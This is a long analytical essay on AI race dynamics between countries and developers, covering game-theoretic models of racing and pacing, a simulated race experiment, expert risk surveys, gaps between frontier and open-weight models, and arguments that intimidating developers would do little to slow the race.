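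If a rival country's AI looks threatening, a government directs more workers, electricity and infrastructure to its own AI. That growth threatens the rival, which can respond in the same way or try to damage the first country's supplies. Even purely commercial growth can therefore set off the security incentive, because a data centre built for office software still adds to national computing power.

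Clancy and Naugle's diagram is a hypothesis that they haven't tested against data, and they assumed from the start that AI becomes an instrument of national power. They say arms races might follow if governments make a rival's relative AI power a focus of their decisions.

The diagram has no numbers, so it can't tell us whether the two countries' reactions would fade or keep growing. A simple example can show what this depends on. Suppose that one country spends an extra amount E on AI, and that each country answers every extra dollar from its rival with k dollars of its own. The responses add up to E + kE + k²E and so on. If k is less than 1:

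Total extra spending = E / (1 − k)

If E is $10 billion and k is 0.5, the two countries together spend an extra $20 billion. If k is 0.9, they spend an extra $100 billion. If k is 1 or more, the responses never shrink, and only a shortage of money, electricity or chips can stop them. The value of k depends heavily on how alarmed each government is, which in turn depends on what its officials believe about the other side.

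AI companies can gain from this alarm, and some have added to it. In early 2025, the White House asked for advice on its upcoming Action Plan, and Abiri collected passages from the companies' replies. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could harm economic competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google also cited national security in asking for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Amazon argued that open markets would best serve the country's economic and security interests.

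Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. It warned that an energy shortage could force American developers to move abroad, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. But it also wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

The companies may have believed all this, and some of their wording echoed a request that already had American "dominance" as its goal. But technology companies also often cite China to resist regulation. In 2018, long before ChatGPT, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

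The Action Plan gave the companies much of the deregulation they wanted, and the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected their praise. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, liked the plan's clear mission to win the AI race. It seems likely that the companies and the administration already wanted similar things and made each other's case more persuasive. Trump had revoked the previous administration's AI order in January 2025, weeks before the companies replied, which suggests that they didn't simply write the policy themselves.

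Abiri worries that this way of talking makes a choice among many reasonable policies seem like a question of national survival, with leniency as the only patriotic answer. Political scientists use the term securitisation for treating a public question as a security threat, which moves decisions from open debate to security agencies. Both Hegseth's strategy and Trump's June memorandum have classified annexes, so the public can't judge the whole policy.

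Treating AI as a national-security matter doesn't always speed companies up, because governments that see AI as a source of power want to control it as well as have it soon. The 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models and the Pentagon's dispute with the company over military use are two examples. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a June executive order that promotes innovation but also directs agencies to develop ways of evaluating advanced AI.

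### Is China running the same race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies risks from AI, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese government sprint towards superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help bring one about. AI Plus's targets for everyday adoption support this view, as does Kyle Chan's account of Chinese companies competing mostly on efficiency and physical products. Xi also called for a strong focus on applications and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" in the April 2025 speech that Abiri quotes as an example of race rhetoric.

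However, as Abiri notes, Beijing makes its policy largely in private, so the lack of an announced AGI programme is only weak evidence that none exists. China's behaviour as a regulator is also ambiguous. In 2023, it dropped a draft requirement that companies get a licence before offering generative AI. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this kind of leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But China kept its security assessments and strict content controls, so it is far from giving up regulation for the sake of speed.

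China could also be a serious rival without sharing the American goal. A country that develops AI mainly for its factories could still end up with models useful to its armed forces. An American official could therefore accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh says about China's intentions and still worry about its capabilities. I think this is the hardest problem for the critics, because intentions can change much faster than a country that has fallen behind can catch up.

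Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions how much being first matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding studied past industrial revolutions and concluded that countries gained power mostly by spreading new general-purpose technologies through their economies, rather than by dominating the most advanced industries. Japan led in several electronics industries in the 1980s, but the United States gained more from computers because it had many more people who could put them to use.

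If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead at the frontier matters much less than a workforce that knows how to use AI. That would weaken the security case for rushing frontier development but strengthen the case for adopting AI quickly. The main counterargument is that Ding's examples all needed many people to apply them. If AI can soon improve itself with little human help, a small lead might grow into a large one, and the historical pattern would be a poor guide.

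Abiri accepts that AI matters for security but denies that dropping safety rules makes a country safer, partly because leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that gives up safeguards therefore gains a brief advantage but creates a lasting danger, including from misuse of its own systems. But people who want to race can use the same figure to argue that any slowdown could lose such a small lead.

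Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race, but that believing in one could lead militaries to cut corners on testing and use unsafe systems. Hegseth's instruction to accept "imperfect alignment" is close to what Scharre warned about.

### How far could these beliefs change?

Part of the security incentive to develop AI would remain almost regardless of opinions about China, because AI is already useful to armed forces. Lackey, for example, describes AI planning software in use at several American military commands. The demand to build the most advanced AI first depends much more on beliefs, especially that a short lead could become permanent and that a rival would exploit it.

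Governments have overestimated their rivals before. In the late 1950s, many Americans thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, US intelligence had satellite photographs and estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, reportedly in part because the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought Congress wouldn't accept fewer. By the time the fear proved exaggerated, the build-up had political support of its own. AI development also has political support of its own, and far more private money than the missile build-up had.

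Officials could still become less alarmed if they had better information about the other side's projects or came to see an uncontrolled AI system as a danger to whoever builds it. Xi has warned about risks, and the Action Plan states that frontier systems are poorly understood, so the two governments at least have a subject to discuss.

Private violence wouldn't resolve any of these security concerns. An attack on an American developer would give US officials no new information about China, and if it seemed to weaken the developer, they would have another reason to step in. Under Trump's June memorandum, agencies are already supposed to help willing companies vet their staff and protect their data centres. Intimidation therefore looks less likely to weaken the security incentive than the economic one, even though security spending funds much less of the work.

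## Do these incentives make racing unavoidable?

The usual argument that developers and states have to race is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply it to two countries that care about relative power. Each country tries to maximise:

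Security = own capability − w × rival's capability

Catalini and colleagues assume that a rival's strength makes a country less secure, and a weight w, which is above zero, measures how much. They also assume that making AI safer slows the growth of its capabilities. A country that slows down for safety while its rival races therefore becomes less secure, so both countries cut safety to the lowest level they will accept.

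Suppose that w is 1.5, and that a country ends up with a capability of 10 if it races and 6 if it is careful. Its security is then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It is careful** | −3 | −9 |
| **It races** | 1 | −5 |

Racing is better by 4 points in either column. But if both countries race they get −5 each, when they could have had −3.

This only works because w is above 1. If w is 0.5, two racing countries get 5 each and two careful ones get 3, so by this measure both do better when they race. The formula also has no term for disaster. Catalini and colleagues justify leaving it out by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while harm from misaligned AI lies in the future. Many officials may well think that way. But without such a term, more capability can never count as harmful, so the conclusion that racing is always the better choice is close to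 an assumption.

### An early model with disaster in it

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race in which haste can cause a disaster. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

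A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety level s slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by m, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But there was already a 1/n chance that the team would win, and in that case the cut has only made disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when:

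s = m / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger m increases safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

With m at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas for the different cases give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
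| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Enmity matters a great deal here. Halving it to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20% for five teams that know nothing.

Surprisingly, information about capabilities generally increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skip precautions, and so does a leader who knows that a rival is close behind. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for everyone's capability to be public than for teams to know only their own. Extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams skip precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

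*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also concludes that more competitors make the race more dangerous. Firms in its model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, presumably because each would still rather achieve it than let a rival do so.

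In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once, can't react to each other, and can't decide against building AI. The model is therefore useful for studying what makes a race more dangerous, but not for determining whether the teams had to race.

### When both sides would rather stop

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives both sides the option of not building. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss from a disaster, and p the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. Building while the rival pauses is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is less than 0 when:

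p > W / (W + D)

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* puts the threshold at a 10% chance of disaster if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each side wants to do what the other does, whether that is pausing or racing.

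At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals do too. However, such public statements don't commit the speakers to anything, and a chief executive who wanted to race would have reasons to say the same thing.

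*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the stag hunt a "trust dilemma" and argues that checks on a rival could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible. The greater the danger, the less certain a country needs to be that its rival will pause. Suppose a joint pause is worth 0, winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and disaster is worth −9, with even odds of winning if both build. At a 20% chance of disaster, pausing is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. At an 11% chance, just over the 10% threshold below which building is always better, it would need to be about 90% sure. The paper's argument is therefore stronger if superintelligence is very dangerous, but government officials would also have to believe that it is.

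Supporters of racing can reply that the rival will race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that nobody can be certain of that, and that one side's restraint makes the other substantially less likely to race. It takes no position on what a country should do if it were certain.

Others still think the prisoner's dilemma is the better description. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that each government would most like to advance while the other pauses. Both also prefer a joint pause to a race, and how strongly each prefers it limits what that government will give up to verify an agreement.

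The disagreement is mostly about how leaders weigh disaster against victory. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. For that person W is enormous, and a 10% risk may not make a pause attractive. Two officials with the same estimate of the danger could therefore have different payoffs from racing and pausing.

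### Racing and pacing over time

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each company picks a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds.

A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the leading company's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk either stays constant or grows with the distance above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the risk immediately, because the existing system stays dangerous until the threshold catches up with its capability.

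In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two companies care only about profit. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate b, so both earn more when they advance together. A disaster caused by either company permanently ends profits for both. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about harm to everyone else.

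They compare two strategies. A company that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two companies level with each other on the threshold both advance at exactly the speed of safety. If one is ahead, it may slow down or pause while the other catches up. The outcome depends on the level of risk:

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), only racing is an equilibrium. A company that races forever can guarantee itself more than pacing would pay, whatever its rival does.
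- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies would earn more by pacing, but one that slows down alone just loses its lead if the other keeps racing.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never stops.

A numerical example shows what the companies are weighing up. Suppose they discount future profits at 10% a year, their profits grow by 6% a year when both race (so a − b is 0.06), and safety advances at half of full speed. Risk above the threshold is constant. Starting level on the threshold, and counting in multiples of today's yearly profit, the two paths are worth:

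Pacing = 1 / (0.10 − 0.5 × 0.06) = 1 / 0.07 ≈ 14.3

Racing = 1 / (0.10 − 0.06 + risk) = 1 / (0.04 + risk)

With no risk of disaster, racing is worth 25. It is worth 20 at a risk of 0.01 a year and only 10 at a risk of 0.06. Racing and pacing are worth the same at a risk of 0.03 a year, which adds up to about a 26% chance of disaster within ten years. Purely profit-seeking companies would therefore accept a lot of danger before pacing became attractive.

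This comparison of payoffs is not the full equilibrium condition. The point where the payoffs are equal is the lower of the two limits, and racing can remain an equilibrium well above it. If a is 0.10 and b is 0.04, racing remains an equilibrium up to a risk of 0.05. If a is 0.16 and b is 0.10, joint growth is still 0.06, but racing remains an equilibrium up to a risk of 0.08. At that point, two racing companies each earn about 40% less than they would have by pacing. The more a company's profits depend on being ahead of its rival, the easier it is for both to get stuck racing.

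Faster safety research helps because companies then give up less by pacing. If safety advanced at 0.8 of full speed, the payoffs would be equal at a risk of just 0.012. However, if a company starts with capabilities far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means years of danger and lost growth, and even companies following the pacing strategy then race.

In this model, the incentives make racing unavoidable only if the risk to the companies themselves is low. In the middle range of risk, the result depends on what each company expects the others to do. Public support for slowing down, such as the Pacing the Frontier statement of 2026, could change those expectations, and therefore the result, without changing anyone's profits.

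Real developers, though, don't know the risk and disagree about it. There are also more than two of them, and their actions affect the pace of safety research. So although a model like this can refute the claim that profit-seeking rivals must always race, we can't use it to determine which range today's companies are in.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep new systems secret until release. If the delay between building and release is L, a company can race for that long before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of L × (1 − g), which its rival can't close by racing too. Unlike proposals in which states threaten to sabotage each other's data centres, pacing here relies on the threat of a return to racing, which deters less when it comes late.

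Delay makes no difference at the extremes. When the risk is below the lower limit, companies won't keep pacing however open they are, and when it's above the upper limit, they can keep pacing even if they are secretive. In between, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With a at 0.10, b at 0.04 and the other numbers from the example, the formula gives these limits:

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
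|---|---|
| 0.031 | about 9 months |
| 0.032 | about 18 months |
| 0.04 | about 9 years |

The market and its numbers are invented, but the pattern seems important. Secrecy does the most damage when companies only slightly prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could help themselves by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their research.

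This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually raises the risk, but the two models let competitors use information differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't respond to what those rivals do, so they can only use the information to decide when to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can see a rival slow down and then slow down themselves.

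Openness can still backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent and companies aren't sure their rivals are rational, faster detection tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first. When trust is moderate, modestly faster monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, although fast enough monitoring restores it. When trust is low, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that a country may rush out an unsafe AGI of its own if it learns that its rival is about to deploy one and it expects to lose everything. The paper proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the prize.

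Miller predicted that violence would make developers more secretive. If he's right, these models suggest it would also make voluntary pacing harder. But a company could keep security details secret without withholding safety information, for example by hiding where its staff work while still letting evaluators measure its systems.

### What people did in a simulated race

In formal models, players work out their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually play. They recruited participants online, paired them and told them each represented a company in a technology race. Their main statistical analyses covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

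In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

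Only players who won or tied risked a personal "setback", which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the Unsafe shares were almost the same, at 56.4% and 55.8%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how they played, but it didn't. They added the 10% group after seeing the first results. That group chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time, so people did respond somewhat to a very large difference in risk.

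Small amounts of cheating paid very well, so choosing Unsafe more than half the time may be less reckless than it seems, even though it could cost a player 90% of their expected winnings. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in a nine-round race is enough to win outright and carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group. The cheater can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and sharing the prize.

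The researchers chose several exploratory analyses after seeing that their predictions had failed. In a simple one, the odds that a person chose Unsafe more than doubled if their rival had just done so. This fits the stag hunt, in which people want to do what the other side does. But the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being riskier than others in general.

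The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step a player was ahead went with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again, perhaps partly because choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead.

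Even a robust result in this game would be weak evidence about companies. A developer's decisions involve boards, investors, staff, regulators and billions of dollars, and it has several rivals whose progress it can only partly see. A setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the disasters in the formal models hurt everyone. And because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much competition increases risk-taking. It does make it plausible that one competitor's risk-taking encourages another's, even with only a few pounds at stake.

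*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with frontier language models as the players and extended it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than people do, which is a reason to be cautious about using them as stand-ins for human decision-makers.

### What experts expect from competition

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing others' answers and reasons. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", where developers or states in an AI race rush to release systems, making unsafe releases more likely.

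Experts gave competition an average expected severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and about a 7% chance if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

Spread evenly over five years, 16.6% is about 3.6% a year. That isn't directly comparable with the 3% at which pacing and racing were equal in the earlier example, because the two numbers measure different things. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to society as a catastrophe, and a developer could survive any of those. The financial threshold is also quite low for this industry, since technology shares lost ten times as much in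 one day on 30 October.

The estimates may also be too high. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and people who specialise in a danger, or volunteer for a survey about it, may be more worried than others. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with good track records do.

The fall from 16.6% to 7% was among the largest for any risk. One explanation is that experts think ordinary policy could do a lot about racing, which would count against the idea that the incentives to race are unstoppable. Another is that a high estimate has more room to fall. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations, and the experts had to imagine for themselves what the pragmatic efforts would be.

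## Would frightening one developer slow the whole race?

In the pacing models, when one company slows down, its rivals may slow down too if they take this as an offer to cooperate. A company that slows down out of fear isn't making that offer, and it might return to full speed as soon as it feels safe. Its rivals could just as easily see a chance to take its customers.

If one developer were frightened into stopping, Yudkowsky expects that its rivals would take its customers. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he makes a similar argument about people at every level of the industry: owners would replace a chief executive, and researchers would find jobs elsewhere. He doesn't think any single researcher is essential, because many people are working on the same problem, and if the person about to make the next advance died in an accident, somebody else would make a different one a few months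 later.

The argument depends most on chips being scarce. Yudkowsky thinks AI development is limited by chips, rather than by land for data centres or the number of companies. While the shortage lasts, another developer will buy any chips that a frightened developer doesn't, so the total amount of AI computing hardly changes. But if nervous investors made the other developers cut their orders too, the spare chips might go unsold.

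Yudkowsky thinks stopping 5% of AI research would only postpone the danger, not make it 5% smaller. He contrasts this with climate campaigns, where preventing one coal-fired power plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, so partial success still helps. His reasoning holds if the harm comes all at once from the first system that nobody can control, but it doesn't apply to harms that grow with the amount of AI in use, such as data centres' electricity use.

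### How far apart are the developers?

Rivals can replace a leading developer quickly only if they are close behind it. Epoch AI compares AI models using an index that combines more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, another 17 models had taken the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none had held it for 100 days.

A company can stay in the lead longer than any one of its models, because its own newer model may replace the older one. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024, OpenAI's o1 replaced it 96 days later, and o1 then led for 98 days, so OpenAI led for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is too small to be sure of.

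Google's recovery in the autumn of 2026 shows how quickly a developer can catch up. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Google seventh, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX's AI business, Moonshot AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, in that order. By the end of the month Google had drawn level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). On 28 October it took first place with a model that only selected users could try at that point (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later it was third, behind newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

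Epoch's index shows a similar jump. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Google's best recent model scored 157 in early September and its successor scored 166 in October, three points behind the leaders' 169. That gap is roughly three months of progress, judging by GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were eight points and about eight and a half months apart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November.

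Which developer leads also depends on the kind of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that OpenAI's model was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in programming. Rivals could therefore replace a lost developer sooner in some fields than in others.

Money and chips aren't enough to produce a frontier model on demand. Google has more money, chips and experienced researchers than almost any other company, yet it went more than seven months without releasing a model above its smaller "Flash" class. Amazon, which has the largest spending plan for 2026, is even further behind with Amazon Ergo, the model it released in December.

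Ergo is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Open-weight models matter for replacement because downloaded copies keep working whatever happens to their developer, and other developers can build on them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The top open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

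Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights in November, and the gap grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Raschka found that several earlier flagship releases also started roughly two to six months behind. DeepSeek-R1, which attracted wide attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind.

Other methods give similar or slightly larger gaps:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. It rises to six months if an open-weight model has to beat the older closed model's score, rather than come close enough that the difference could be chance.
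- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best systems.

Models with similar scores may not be equally useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. But Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave AI models some of its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. A customer who lost access to a closed model might therefore find a cheap substitute for only some jobs.

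If the leading developer stopped and the next one carried on at its usual speed, the frontier would be delayed by about the gap between them. In late 2026 that would probably be between a few weeks and a few months. The delay could be longer if all the leading developers stopped. The others would have further to go, and they would no longer have the leaders' new releases to study or the leaders' results to show them what is possible. It's harder to say how fast they would move without that help.

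### A contest among five firms

The gaps show how close the rivals are, but not how they would react if one of them were frightened. Economists often study this kind of question with a Tullock contest, a model in which each competitor's chance of winning a prize depends on its effort relative to the others'.

Suppose that n firms compete for a prize worth V. Firm i chooses an amount of effort xᵢ, and each unit costs it cᵢ. If X is the total effort of all the firms, firm i wins with probability xᵢ / X, as if each unit of effort were a lottery ticket. Its expected profit is:

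Profit = V × xᵢ / X − cᵢ × xᵢ

One more unit of effort raises the firm's chance of winning by about (X − xᵢ) / X². The firm keeps adding effort until that extra chance is worth exactly what it costs:

V(X − xᵢ) / X² = cᵢ

Solving this for one firm's effort, and then adding up the efforts of all n firms, gives:

xᵢ = X(1 − cᵢX / V)

X = V(n − 1) / (sum of all the firms' unit costs)

Now take five equal firms with a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1. Total effort is 80, or 16 each. Suppose that threats raise one firm's costs by 20%, because it has to pay for guards, insurance and higher wages. The table compares this with some other changes:

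| Change | Each firm with higher costs | Each other firm | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16 | 80 |
| One firm's costs rise 20% | 5.9 | 17.8 | 76.9 |
| The same, with a 4% larger prize | 6.2 | 18.5 | 80 |
| One firm leaves | – | 18.8 | 75 |
| All five firms' costs rise 20% | 13.3 | – | 66.7 |

Total effort falls by just 3.8%, even though the frightened firm cuts its own effort by 63%. Each rival raises its effort by 11% because winning has become easier, and together the rivals make up about 70% of the loss. Looking only at the frightened firm would therefore greatly overstate how much the threats slowed the race. Each rival's expected profit rises by a third.

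Making the prize only 4% larger is enough to restore the total. An attack could itself enlarge the prize, for example if a worried government placed bigger orders with the remaining firms.

When a general rule raises every firm's costs by 20%, no firm can gain by expanding as a rival cuts back. Total effort falls by 16.7%, more than four times as much as when only one firm's costs rise. The rule doesn't reduce any firm's expected profit, because each of the five spends as much money as before and still has a one-in-five chance of the prize, although that money buys less effort. If real companies were in this position, they would have much less reason to fight a rule that covered all of them than one that covered only some.

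The assumed 20% rise in costs is probably more than intimidation would cause. In the earlier example of the four largest technology companies, spending an extra $1 billion a year on security raised the amount they had to recover each year by only about 0.5%.

The contest also assumes that firms adjust immediately, whereas a new data centre takes years to build. Until rivals had time to expand, the fall in total effort could be closer to the frightened firm's entire loss, which is 12.6% of the original total. But if effort mostly means using chips and their supply is fixed, rivals might take over every chip the frightened firm gave up, and total effort might not fall at all.

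The model leaves out newcomers and disasters, and its firms can't learn from each other's work. It also assumes the other four firms aren't frightened. If fear spread to all of them, the result would be closer to the general rule, at least until governments stepped in to protect them.

Finally, the delay depends on how effort translates into progress. Suppose a particular AI system is four years away. If progress is proportional to effort, the 3.8% cut delays the system by about two months. If progress rises only with the square root of effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to happen in order, the delay is about one month. The general rule delays it by nearly ten months in the first case and nearly five in the second.

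### Delay, indispensable people and a small industry

Even if pressure didn't stop AI, a two-month delay could help by giving safety researchers more time, if they kept up their pace. But in the four-year example, a fall of less than 4% in the pace of safety work would cancel the benefit. The work could easily slow by that much if companies became warier of outsiders or if talented people avoided the field.

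It also matters which developer slows down. Threats don't reliably target the most reckless company, nor is that company the most likely to give in. If a relatively careful developer lost ground, frontier AI might arrive two months later but be built by a less careful company. Fear hinders a developer only while people believe the threat, so sustaining the delay would take repeated violence, which would hurt more people and bring a stronger police response each time.

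Some leaders may be much harder to replace than Yudkowsky suggests. Founders persuade investors, attract researchers and hold rival factions together, and a successor might do all this badly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. His staff evidently thought he mattered, but they were planning to continue similar work at Microsoft, so even the collapse of OpenAI might not have removed much effort from the race.

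Amazon's slow progress also suggests that a strong research team is hard to build from nothing. But removing someone's expertise would stop the race only if nobody else had it, and several companies already have teams capable of frontier work. Colleagues also know most of what a departing leader or researcher knows.

The small size of the industry is a better objection. In the contest, when one of n equal firms leaves, total effort falls by this fraction:

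1 / (n − 1)²

That is 6.25% with five firms but 25% with three, and the figures are the same whether the firm left because of bankruptcy, a merger or a court order. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count, Yudkowsky is too quick to dismiss the number of companies. But three is probably too low, because Google was in seventh place less than eight weeks before it took the lead, and two of the developers above it in September were Chinese.

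Developers also share some suppliers. If one of those suppliers had serious trouble, costs would rise for every developer and none could gain by taking a rival's place, so the replacement argument is weaker here. But demand for AI would remain, so customers and governments would pay a great deal to restore the supply and protect it afterwards. Other industries use the same technology. Miller warns that hospitals and emergency services share cloud providers with AI companies, so disruption could kill people who have nothing to do with the race.

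Having only a few suppliers helps governments far more than it could help private groups. A government can put conditions on what those suppliers sell and keep the conditions in place for years, without destroying anything or hurting anyone.

### The predicted backlash

If the replacement argument is right, intimidation would probably achieve little. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that it would even make matters worse. Miller wrote "would likely" in most of these predictions and cited no evidence for them, so they began as conjecture. His claim about momentum could be right even if all of them were wrong.

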